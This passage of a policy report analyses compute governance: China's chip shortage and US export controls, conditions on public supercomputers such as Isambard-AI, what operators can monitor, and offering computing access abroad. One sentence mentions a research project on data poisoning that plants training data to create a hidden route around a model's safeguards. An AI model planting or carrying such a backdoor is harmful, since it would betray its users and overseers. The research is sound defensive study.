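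Newer Chinese chips are scarce instead because manufacturers cannot meet demand. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year on its most suitable lines, while demand exceeds 4.2 million, according to 赛格大道. Reuters notes that American restrictions on manufacturing equipment limit how fast SMIC can expand. James (2026) points out in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that the draft national plan could run into the same limit. Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by renting computing abroad, but the American rule of November 2026 now restricts this.

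### Did the controls strengthen the system or weaken it?

American controls appear to have influenced what the Chinese state bought more than its decision to build a self-sufficient public computing system. The government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing eight months before the first American controls on AI chips, and Chinese laboratories were designing supercomputer processors well before the refusals of 2015. But a centre on the Entity List could hardly plan its next machine around American chips, and the government's instructions to use Chinese AI chips came after three years of tightening rules. Those instructions also guaranteed Chinese chipmakers a market that they had struggled to win from Nvidia.

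China's state computing system is much closer to self-sufficiency in scientific computing than in AI. LineShine, which uses Chinese processors, leads the world on two scientific tests. But Chinese companies are paying three times last year's price for H200 chips, which Nvidia announced in 2023. They would not do this if China had enough good AI chips of its own.

The other reading, that the controls made China's system more expensive and weaker for AI, has stronger support. American limits on SMIC's equipment can directly reduce the supply of Chinese AI chips, and the power discounts show that data centres using those chips needed help with their running costs. But nobody has published a comparison of the cost per unit of useful AI work in a state-funded centre using Chinese chips and a similar one using Nvidia's, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

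The controls are only partly to blame for what has gone wrong. Local governments would probably have built too many data centres even without them, as they have overbuilt in other industries. And since early 2026 the Chinese government has kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that American officials were willing to let companies buy. Fear that the United States could cut off supplies again helps to explain that decision, but the resulting shortage comes from Chinese policy rather than an American ban.

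The success of Chinese AI models is also poor evidence of what a researcher could train in a state-funded data centre. Everlyn and colleagues call GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 the latest in a run of striking open releases, but private companies made both, and such companies can combine Chinese chips with imported ones and with computing power they rent abroad.

Records of use by type of chip would help to separate these causes. If centres with Chinese chips were much emptier than Nvidia-based ones in the same province, the likely reason would be software and hardware. If both were equally empty, local overbuilding would be a better explanation. If the government later admits the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong and companies quickly stop renting Chinese chips, they were probably renting them only because they had no alternative.

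## Can a government steer AI development through the terms of public compute?

A government that runs a supercomputer chooses which projects get time on it, sets conditions for users and can shut out anyone who breaks them. These powers give it considerable influence over academic AI research and some over start-ups, but very little over the companies that train the most capable models, because those companies have far more computing power of their own.

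### What the operator of a public machine can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles a data centre operator could play in regulating AI. A securer protects models and data from theft. A record keeper logs who used which hardware and for how long. A verifier checks customers' identities and whether their work matches what they declared. An enforcer limits or ends access for those who break the rules. The paper is mainly about commercial cloud companies, but a public operator has the same technical means.

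The table shows what a commercial operator can usually observe, according to the paper.

| Information | Can the operator see it? | Can a user disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, organisation, login location | Yes | Often |
| Number of chips and hours | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between computers | Yes | Partly, probably by slowing the job |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Yes, with existing tools | Partly, probably by slowing the job |
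| Code, training data and model settings | Not normally | – |

Chip-hours alone can settle some questions. In 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, let projects apply for up to 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. Even if every chip ran at its peak 16-bit speed throughout, such a project could perform at most

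(1.4 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations.

An allocation limited to 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations is half the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the operator can rule out a training run that reaches the threshold without looking at any code. Heim and colleagues call this method compute accounting. It can fail if a developer trains a model partly on one operator's machine and continues on another's.

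It is harder to tell what kind of job is running. Training a large model keeps many chips evenly busy for weeks, with regular traffic between them and little to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, using measurements from a set of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and that real users would be less predictable.

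An error rate of 5 per cent would also be too high for routine enforcement. Suppose 10 jobs out of 10,000 broke the rules, and the software misclassified 5 per cent of all jobs. It would flag about 500 compliant jobs along with nine or ten that broke the rules.

A public operator has less need to guess how its computers will be used, because applicants describe their projects before they get any computing time. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) lists each project leader on its website, with their institution, a project abstract and the resources they received. Cloud companies don't normally publish such details about their customers.

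The University of Bristol can also ask about things it cannot observe. Its *Access Terms* require users of Isambard-AI to provide information about their software, data and results if the university reasonably requests it to check that they are following the rules. The university may share project details with UKRI and, where the law requires, with other authorities. But someone first has to suspect a problem. If a team with an award for protein research trained a model to find software flaws instead, its chip-hours would look normal.

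Security limits the work a public machine can take on. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful operator and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not expert hackers working for a state. A leading developer would therefore have good reason to keep an unreleased model off a machine with hundreds of outside users, even for a government safety test.

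### Who gets time, and for what

The government allocates most of Isambard-AI's capacity and the University of Bristol allocates 5 per cent, according to *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025). In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promises to favour large projects that match national priorities, under the principle of "Inclusivity, but not equality". The roadmap sets up one track for general use and another for scientific missions, and reserves capacity for two government bodies: the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.

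Awards vary widely in size. The smallest come through the Gateway route, which UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes as suitable for first-time users and testing code. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the limit for start-ups.

| Route | Chip-hours per project | Chips running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 5 for three months |
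| AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 to 160 for a year |
| Sovereign AI start-ups | Up to 1 million | 114 for a year |

Isambard-AI supplies about 47.7 million chip-hours a year, so 34 awards of the largest size would use them all. Officials can therefore decide how most of the machine's capacity is used by choosing a few dozen projects.

Safety research was a main reason for building Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* says the grant pays for "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", and *Schedule 1* lists AI safety research first among the machine's purposes. When the UK government announced the investment, it promised priority access to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. The roadmap guarantees the institute capacity for testing models and studying the risks, and lets it decide how to use its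 share, but doesn't specify how many chips or hours it will get.

Safety is less prominent in the routes open to everyone else. UKRI's open access call gives priority to materials science, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Gateway reviewers ask whether a project supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other priorities, though Gateway's suggested topics include resisting attacks and detecting bias. Sovereign AI lists "trust & assurance" among its focus areas, alongside next-generation models and dual-use systems.

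The government also supports safety research with private computing power. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as intended, had £5 million in Amazon cloud credits to distribute, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). At $2 an hour, the credits would buy about 3.3 million H100-hours, or 7 per cent of what Isambard-AI supplies in a year. The AI Security Institute reports that the project's grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, which could matter a good deal to a small field.

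In the United States, the NAIRR pilot's first call, in early 2024, asked for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and reviewers judged proposals partly on their fit with that theme (NAIRR Pilot, *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*). *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) includes trustworthy AI among the programme's aims. The pilot soon broadened its calls. The general focus areas in *NAIRR Program*, from the Argonne laboratory's computing centre (ALCF), are mostly about using AI for science, although they also cover privacy and training in responsible use. A safety priority can fade within a few funding rounds if the programme doesn't reserve capacity for it.

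EuroHPC does less to steer AI work towards particular subjects. Half its capacity is for researchers in the EU, and member states control the rest, according to *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute. In 2025 EuroHPC offered companies three ways to use its AI Factories, based mainly on how much computing they needed: Playground for up to 5,000 chip-hours, Fast Lane for up to 50,000 and Large Scale for more. Scientists apply through separate calls.

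The effect of public computing time is hard to measure because a good team that misses out may find computing time elsewhere. UKRI could measure it more easily than most funders because it sorts applications into tiers by quality and, when it cannot support all of a tier, chooses partly by lottery. Comparing the work of successful and unsuccessful applicants from the same tier a few years later would give a fair estimate of what the computing time achieved.

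### Emergency reallocation

The main precedent for redirecting public machines in a crisis is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House announced in March 2020. Its first members included the Department of Energy, NSF, NASA, IBM and several other companies and universities. Researchers sent proposals to a single website. One committee judged the science, and another matched successful projects with suitable machines. The consortium's capacity grew from about 330 petaflops to about 600, supplied by 43 members. It supported more than 100 projects on topics such as possible drugs, the structure of the virus and the spread of infection.

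Members gave their time voluntarily, so the government did not need new powers. They already had the machines and the staff to run them, so they could start quickly. The benefit to patients is much harder to measure, because a promising simulation still had to lead to laboratory work and clinical trials.

The British government has since written a similar power into its terms. UKRI and the ministry may pause a project on Isambard-AI to make room for urgent national needs, although they promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. The roadmap gives public health threats and security as examples of such needs. The government could also use this power in an emergency caused by AI, for example by giving the AI Security Institute most of the machine for a week if a newly released model seemed dangerous.

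### The conditions users accept

Each user of Isambard-AI agrees to a contract with the University of Bristol on behalf of their institution. The table lists the main conditions and the ethics requirement in UKRI's application process, with an assessment of how well the university could check them.

| Condition | Can the operator check it? |
|---|---|
| Use the machine only for the approved project | It can count chip-hours, but has to ask about the content |
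| Share useful results with the public | Yes, after the project ends |
| Make no commercial use of the machine | Only partly, since someone may sell the results years later |
| Exchange data only with approved locations | Mostly, from network records |
| Plan for ethical risks | Reviewers see the plan, but not whether the team follows it |
| Provide information on request | Yes |

The ban on commercial use already has exceptions, since the Sovereign AI Unit gives start-ups time on the same machine, presumably under separate agreements.

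Britain does not restrict its public compute to civilian use. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited projects in defence and national security, and UKRI's Gateway route lists defence among the industries it wants to help. The Access Terms exclude only work above the lowest level of government security classification. The EU is stricter in principle, because Horizon Europe, the research programme that helps fund EuroHPC, supports only civil research.

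American programmes put more weight on openness. ACCESS, an NSF-funded network of research machines, grants computing time for "open research intended for publication", according to its *Acceptable Use Policy*. The NAIRR Pilot also has an openness rule for research products. Davies and Vipra found that open publication and particular licences were the most common conditions in the countries they studied. They suggest that programmes could also ask users to share trained models and test them for safety, with advice from regulators.

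Operators can easily punish a user who breaks the rules. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing can stop a running program, suspend an account or close it. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy*, a minor breach may be reported to the project leader, while a serious one normally leads to suspension during an investigation. Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that durable shared resources tend to have graduated penalties like these, as well as monitors who answer to the users. UKRI can in turn inspect the university's financial records for the grant, and the university must report any formal misconduct investigation within a month.

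The best-known public case of enforcement involved bitcoin mining. In 2014 NSF's inspector general reported that a researcher had earned between $8,000 and $10,000 by mining bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities, using computing time worth more than $150,000. Both universities ended the researcher's access, and NSF suspended the researcher from all federal funding. The case shows that operators can catch and punish misuse, but mining is fairly easy to recognise, and no comparable case has tested the ethics or publication conditions for AI.

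Cutting off an account can also come too late, because once a user has downloaded a trained model, it can run on any suitable computer. Bristol could sue for breach of contract, but a court case would be slow and would not retrieve the copies.

### Leading developers don't need the computing time

Conditions on public compute bind only those who want to use it. UKRI's largest open access award is 1.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $2.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. Meta's Prometheus site can supply that many H100-hours in less than two hours.

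A developer will normally accept a condition only if it gives up less by complying than the computing time is worth. A Gateway award is worth about $20,000 at the same price. A doctoral student who already planned to publish gives up nothing by agreeing to do so, but a start-up that had to release a valuable model would do better to rent the chips. Strict terms therefore tend to attract people who would have followed them anyway and drive away those whose behaviour they might have changed.

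Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes another voluntary scheme with a reward that leading developers might value more. Companies that met the standards of a private, government-authorised body would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing has little use for a few million chip-hours, but it might accept outside supervision to reduce its legal risk.

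### What the terms can still influence

One reply to this objection is that public projects can set norms that private developers later adopt. In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained a language model called BLOOM with 176 billion parameters on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Its licence let anyone use the model but banned certain harmful uses. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, adopted a similar licence later that year. The example is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the licence themselves, without the French state requiring it. The adoption of similar licences also doesn't show that users obey them.

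In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a language model they had trained on Alps, another public supercomputer. They published their methods and data sources, and left out material from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use it. This showed that developers can build a capable model under such rules, which may make it harder for companies to argue that the rules are impractical. But a company can still decide that the extra data is worth more than the reputation it would gain by following them.

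Independent evaluation is a stronger reply. The AI Security Institute does not need a machine as large as a leading developer's to test a model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Public compute lets the institute run long experiments without asking a cloud company for credits, and possibly without revealing the tests to a company whose models it is studying. It can download open models, but more chips would not give it access to closed ones, which requires the developer's agreement or a law that compels access.

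Public machines also support research with no obvious commercial backer. Isambard-AI's projects include language models for Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish, and a study of whether apps for detecting skin cancer work less well on some skin tones, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Other projects study how to train secure AI agents and how easy they are to corrupt. Alam (2025) lists an early British project on data poisoning, which tested how easily an attacker could plant training data that creates a hidden way round a model's safeguards. Researchers on such a project have to train models themselves and control exactly what training data they use, which they can't do if they only have access to a finished commercial model.

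Allocating public compute probably has the most influence when it supports work that companies have little incentive to do. A company may neglect the Cornish language because few people would pay for it, or avoid publishing a flaw in its own product. A few hundred thousand chip-hours can make such research possible, and other developers can use the results whether or not they accepted any public terms.

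### Fears of a subsidy for large companies

Davies and Vipra warn that governments can spend taxpayers' money on public compute without securing much public benefit, a problem they call value capture. Most of the hardware money goes to a few dominant suppliers, and large developers may seek to train models on public machines and keep all the profit. Voucher schemes carry a similar risk, because the state may simply pay cloud companies more. Some of the study's interviewees added that a government buying hardware only for AI has fewer suppliers to choose from and less bargaining power. In 2021, when NAIRR was still a proposal, two American research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, raised the related concern that it would make universities more dependent on the largest technology companies.

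Donated computing power complicates the argument. Davies and Vipra report that the NAIRR pilot combined $30 million in federal funding with $80 million in private contributions. The donors included Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Iowa State University's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. In the short run, these companies gave more than the government, but cloud credits can cost a company much less than their listed price, and a student who learns to use one company's system may become its customer for years.

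Several of Britain's terms limit how much it subsidises users. Under the Gateway route, computing time can cover at most 50 per cent of a large company's costs for an industrial research project, or 25 per cent for later-stage development. For small companies, the limits are 70 and 45 per cent. The Sovereign AI Unit also invests in some of the start-ups it supports, so taxpayers may share in their success. In early 2025, Davies and Vipra found that programmes rarely used equity or profit-sharing.

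There is less protection against dependence on suppliers. The roadmap promises to buy from a range of companies and to reserve some capacity for new types of chip. In October 2026 UKRI's Gateway route switched from Dawn, the Cambridge machine with Intel chips, to Zenith, which was built with AMD. This gives Nvidia some competition, but not from a British company. UKRI also lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel, HPE and Dell as partners in the programme. Davies and Vipra recommend that an independent body with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies should manage allocation, and that officials should wait before taking jobs with companies they regulated. They also argue that governments will need competition law, because public machines alone cannot break up a concentrated market. The critics are right about the dependence on suppliers, but a university with no computing power would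 be no more independent.

### Fears of political control

Allocating public compute can also give ministers power over what researchers study. Officials share the final decision on UKRI's open access awards. Under the Gateway route, either UKRI or the ministry can decide, and applicants are asked to explain how their project serves the government's priorities. A scientist whose work embarrassed the government might reasonably worry that their next application would be rejected.

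Research funders' past behaviour gives this fear some basis. In April 2025 NSF, which runs the NAIRR pilot, began cancelling grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities, including grants for work on misinformation, and it eventually cancelled more than 1,000. These grants provided money rather than computing time, but an agency that can cancel grants can usually withdraw computing time too.

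Governments have always chosen broad fields for public research, and voters can reasonably expect them to. Favouring fusion over marketing software is different from rejecting a study because of its likely findings. Good procedures can help keep the two separate. In UKRI's open access call, applicants review up to five of their competitors' proposals, and a lottery between equally good projects makes it harder for officials to pick a favourite. Publishing every award, as the NAIRR pilot does, lets outsiders see patterns.

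These safeguards protect individual decisions better than they protect the priorities. In Ostrom's account, the people affected by a shared resource's rules help to change them. British applicants judge one another's proposals, but the government sets the criteria. An independent board could set those criteria instead, within a broad public mandate. Bristol's own 5 per cent share, about 270 chips, gives one university a little freedom from national priorities.

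Evaluating models creates a more specific conflict of interest. When the government published its roadmap, the department responsible for the AI Security Institute also contained the Sovereign AI Unit, which had formed partnerships with the developers Anthropic and Cohere. The institute might have to report a serious flaw in a product from a company its own department was working with. The roadmap says the institute needs to work independently, but a legal right to publish its findings would protect that independence better than a reserved share of Isambard-AI.

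### Which aims need a law

The terms of access to public compute are well suited to making publicly funded research more open, supporting neglected subjects and giving independent testers the computing power they need. They can also allow a government to redirect a national supercomputer in an emergency. A government can do all of this through contracts and budgets, and can change the terms as it learns.

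A government cannot use the terms of public compute to find out who is training the largest models on private machines, require tests before release or stop a dangerous system in a company's own data centre. It needs a law that applies whether or not a developer seeks state support. The EU's AI Act already places duties on developers of the largest models wherever they train them.

Heim and colleagues describe how a law could also use private data centres to check compliance. The operator would identify which of its cluster types are large enough to train a leading model. It would verify the identity of any customer seeking one, ask what the customer planned to do with it, and compare the answer with chip-hours and other measurements. The law could forbid the operator to supply the chips until the customer proved that it had notified the government. Most customers would be too small to face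 these checks.

The same duties would have to cover companies that train models in their own data centres, because otherwise developers could avoid the law by not renting compute. But a company has a reason to overlook its own violations, so an outside inspector would need access to its records. International agreement would also be necessary, because developers could otherwise move their training to a country with weaker rules.

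Public machines could help prepare for such a law. Researchers have few realistic records for testing software that identifies training runs, and commercial customers have little reason to provide them. A public operator could ask volunteers to label their jobs, have some try to disguise what they were doing, and publish the software's error rates. Isambard-AI is too small to reproduce the largest training runs, but a method that failed there would be unlikely to work on a cluster a hundred times its size.

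## Can offering computing access abroad replace or support chip restrictions?

A country that controls the supply of AI chips could offer other countries computing time instead of the chips. This could support chip restrictions by giving friendly governments a reason to accept them. It is unlikely to replace the restrictions, because a government that can buy chips freely has little reason to rent computing time on another country's conditions. So far the United States has mostly offered chips with conditions attached, or data centres that American companies run, and very little computing time as such.

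### Why access is easier to control than a chip

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, set out the case in a comment to BIS. It has four steps:

1. An exporter can check the first buyer of a chip, but has little control over who gets it next.
2. The chip keeps working whatever the buyer does with it, and the buyer can combine many small shipments into one large cluster.
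3. A company that rents out chips can check who its customers are, already counts their usage for billing, and can cut them off at any time.
4. A government can therefore afford to allow more remote access than chip exports, because it can change its mind later.

Heim and Egan therefore advised against barring all Chinese customers from American clouds. They wanted cloud companies to check anyone seeking enough computing for a training run above 10^26 operations, and to refuse organisations on the Entity List. They warned that a wider ban would send customers to less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own capacity. The remote access rule of November 2026 is much stricter. Its threshold is about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

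As with public machines, ending a customer's access comes too late once they have downloaded a trained model. Location also matters, because no chip leaves the country if the data centre is in the United States. The Department of Energy's INCITE programme already gives foreign scientists computing time this way, on a small scale. If an American company runs the data centre abroad, it can still shut out customers, but thieves or the host government could take the chips.

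### The recipient's objection

A provider can pressure whoever depends on its service by threatening to end it. In a dispute, a government may lose access to rented chips the same day, but it can keep using chips it owns.

An American decision in June 2026 made this fear more concrete. According to *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026), the Commerce Department gave the AI developer Anthropic 90 minutes' notice to restrict its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to American citizens. Anthropic could not set up the necessary checks in time, so it withdrew both models worldwide. The government restored access 18 days later, according to an article in Lawfare. The order concerned models rather than rented chips, but a foreign health ministry that relied on either model would have lost access too.

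An owner of chips still needs new ones eventually, but that need grows over years, which leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier. A supplier of computing time could reassure its customers by promising long notice before cutting them off and listing the only grounds for doing so. Each promise would reduce the control that made remote access attractive to the supplier.

### What is on offer

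The table compares the main arrangements. The Secure Chips Agreement and the allied training project are only proposals.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machine | What the recipient must accept |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Depends on the package | Mostly American technology and no Chinese suppliers |
| American chip deal with Qatar | American companies for two-thirds of the chips, a Qatari company for the rest | Security rules, customer checks and American monitoring |
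| Secure Chips Agreement | The importing country or its companies | Regulation of large training runs, a chip register and audits |
| Allied training project | The joint project | Training the largest models only at shared, secure sites |
| EuroHPC | EuroHPC and the national centre that hosts the machine | A share of the cost and common access rules |
| Chinese offers | A Chinese cloud company, or the recipient with Chinese support | Chinese technology and standards, and some American legal risk |

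### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created this programme by executive order in July 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, says it aims to make the United States the world's supplier of AI, draw partners into an American-led system and counter Chinese influence. Groups of companies put together packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications, which American diplomats promote to foreign buyers.

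The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) allows the hardware part of a package to be cloud services as well as chips. It requires applicants to explain who would own and operate the equipment, but does not prescribe an answer. The recipient could therefore get its own machine or only access to someone else's.

The rules are firmer about where the technology comes from. American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, though the department can make exceptions. This threshold may be difficult to meet because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. No company from a "country of concern", such as China, may take part, even as a subcontractor. A foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only in its home country.

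Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the programme's rollout as delayed and at times confused. It had 78 applications by July, and on 16 November the Commerce Department selected 33 groups for the programme, now renamed the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "super intelligence"). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the selected groups get help from American diplomats, faster export control reviews and referrals for federal financing. Selection does not bring an export contract or guarantee an export licence, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

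On the same day, BIS published its licence requirement for Brazil and four other countries. An American trade official can now recommend a package to a Brazilian ministry, but the ministry needs a licence from BIS, part of the same department, to import the chips in it. American companies can usually import chips there without a licence, so packages of rented computing will be easier to sell than packages that include chips.

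Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. CNAS (2025) recommended spending scarce public money on "swing markets", countries where companies may invest less than American strategic interests warrant. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering a full package. This makes the programme more useful to a small country that needs only computing time, but it also lets a company more easily seek public help with a sale it has nearly closed.

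### Pax Silica and the Qatar deal

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. In its founding declaration of December 2025, members said they intended to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern and to build trusted data centres and models, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. The group had 24 member countries by late June 2026 (The National, 2026), and the European Commission signed for the EU that month. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the group as more transactional than the Biden administration's policies and less focused on restricting access to the most advanced AI.

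The group's money has so far gone to trade rather than computing. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department is seeking to spend up to $50 million on a system to verify and speed up shipments, starting with Panama's ports. A separate $250 million fund was still a proposal in December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

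In November, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Singapore signed it, as Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, and came under the new licence requirement the same week, so membership evidently does not give a country easier access to chips.

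Bilateral deals have produced firmer numbers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 to American-operated data centres in Qatar. Qatar must accept customer checks and controls on physical and remote access, and BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement mentions no limit on when the United States could stop supplies.

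In the United Arab Emirates, a May 2025 plan was for 500,000 advanced chips a year, but G42's authorisation that November covered the equivalent of 35,000. Both figures are limits on licences and do not show how many chips were delivered.

### Chips in return for safeguards

The American deals mainly protect the chips and check who uses them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes also requiring countries to regulate AI development to get chips. An international agency would check whether each country supervised its largest training runs properly, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that passed this check could import the most advanced chips.

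The agreement would start with a register that gives every such chip a unique number. It would then add random audits and a record of each change of owner, and later perhaps security features on the chips. Belfield describes one method in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, without revealing the run's content. Belfield considers the chip supply chain easier to control than the nuclear one, because many steps in chipmaking depend on one to three companies each, while each controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers.

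The agreement would not solve the problem that Heim and Egan started from, because a country could import its chips and then stop complying. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device three years later. Threatening to withhold new supplies should work better for chips than for reactors, since chips become outdated within a few years, but AI can advance a lot in that time.

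Belfield's other proposal comes closer to shared access. The United States, its allies and private companies would train the largest models together at a few highly secure sites, starting with a pilot and later absorbing the remaining separate projects. Allies would get a say and a share of the benefits without each needing an enormous data centre. But the leading companies would have to give up their independence, and they have little apparent reason to do so voluntarily.

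Neither arrangement exists. Belfield expected them to take years or decades, and the United States has since moved away from them. The American requirement to report large training runs, one of the first steps the plan relied on, ended in January 2025.

### Shared machines in Europe

EuroHPC shows that states can pool computing under common rules. It owns its largest supercomputers, including LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany, and a national centre in the host country runs each one. A Portuguese researcher who uses JUPITER depends on Germany to keep it running, but shared ownership and EU law make it much harder for the German government to cut off that researcher than for a foreign cloud company to do so.

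The AI gigafactories, the part of the plan that would matter most for large AI models, are still only planned. The European Union has set up a €20 billion facility for them, but García-Herrero and Dutta report that in early 2026 it had only asked for expressions of interest. They also note that EuroHPC has no common arrangements for testing models or for deciding which machine should take over essential work in a crisis.

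García-Herrero and Dutta want a wider coalition in which the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each contribute what they do best, as European countries did to build Airbus aircraft. They acknowledge that a member might keep its chips for itself once it had enough. A coalition across three regions would also lack the EU budget and courts that hold EuroHPC together. Pooling does not protect members against a refusal to sell them replacement chips.

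### Chinese offers to developing countries

China sells data centres and cloud services abroad as part of its Digital Silk Road. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) describes these as ready-made systems that lower the cost of adopting AI but tie a country closely to Chinese technology and standards. The count by Hawkins and colleagues implies that at least 17 of the 39 AI cloud regions that Chinese companies ran were outside China.

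Offers of Chinese AI chips have made less progress. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The ministry withdrew the remarks a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no such chips in Malaysia. BIS had warned that month that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export law, so a country that accepted them risked trouble with the United States.

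Supply is the other obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that China's chip shortage makes Chinese companies serve customers at home and give up markets such as India. If so, chip restrictions on China directly help American companies sell abroad.

China also gains influence abroad through its open models, which it can export without shipping chips. An article in Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the share of Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter attracts users who compare prices, so the share is probably lower elsewhere. A government can run these models on American chips, and no one can withdraw a model it has already downloaded.

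### Is restriction alone enough?

In *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report, Egan (2025) accepts that export controls have helped the United States stay ahead, but argues that they can't keep it there on their own. Smugglers get chips into China, and the Chinese government has put close to $100 billion into a fund for its own chip industry. Allies increasingly resent American controls and want suppliers elsewhere. American developers struggle to find enough electricity at home, while richer countries with spare energy are eager to build.

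Egan recommends stronger enforcement and more generous offers. The largest training sites would stay in the United States and its closest allies, while other partners would get less computing, but enough to run useful applications. The report names the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom as priorities. Brazil instead became one of the five countries with a new licence requirement.

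A critic could reply that smaller amounts do not stay harmless. By Egan's own figure, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. A partner with a tenth of the leading developer's computing could therefore match today's best model in about

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months.

The leader would have better models by then. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if a better one exists, so the delay is useful mainly if the leader uses it to strengthen defences.

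The distinction between large and small is also hard to maintain in practice. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would draw five gigawatts, as much as Belfield estimated the world's largest training run might need in 2030. Whether that counts as a modest share for a partner depends almost entirely on who operates the site and who its customers are.

Sending chips to more countries also gives smugglers more places to obtain them, as American concern about South-East Asia illustrates. Offering computing time instead reduces this risk because the operator keeps the chips, but resellers can still hide the real user. The Lawfare article on Chinese models argues that restrictions failed to open a lasting gap between American and Chinese models and may have helped to close it. However, the prices Chinese companies now pay for older Nvidia chips suggest that the controls did make a difference.

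Egan's combination of the two policies is more convincing than either alone, provided that partners get access in a form the supplier can supervise. Its weak point is still that a recipient government without an alternative is unlikely to rely on access that the supplier can withdraw at 90 minutes' notice.

### How large a reserve would make dependence reversible?

García-Herrero and Dutta argue that a modest pool of shared computing, which they compare to a spare wheel, would be enough to keep essential services running while its members negotiated. It would not free them from American or Chinese technology. Song and colleagues likewise think that countries need some domestic capacity for health care and national security, though they believe governments often overstate how much.

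García-Herrero and Dutta do not give a size, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose 10 million workers in hospitals, tax offices and other essential services each need a model to write 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) a day, or 200 billion in total. DeepSeek reported that in one day in February 2025 it generated 168 billion tokens for its users with an average of about 1,814 H800 chips. If all the work falls within eight hours, the reserve needs three times as many chips as it would if the work were spread over the day:

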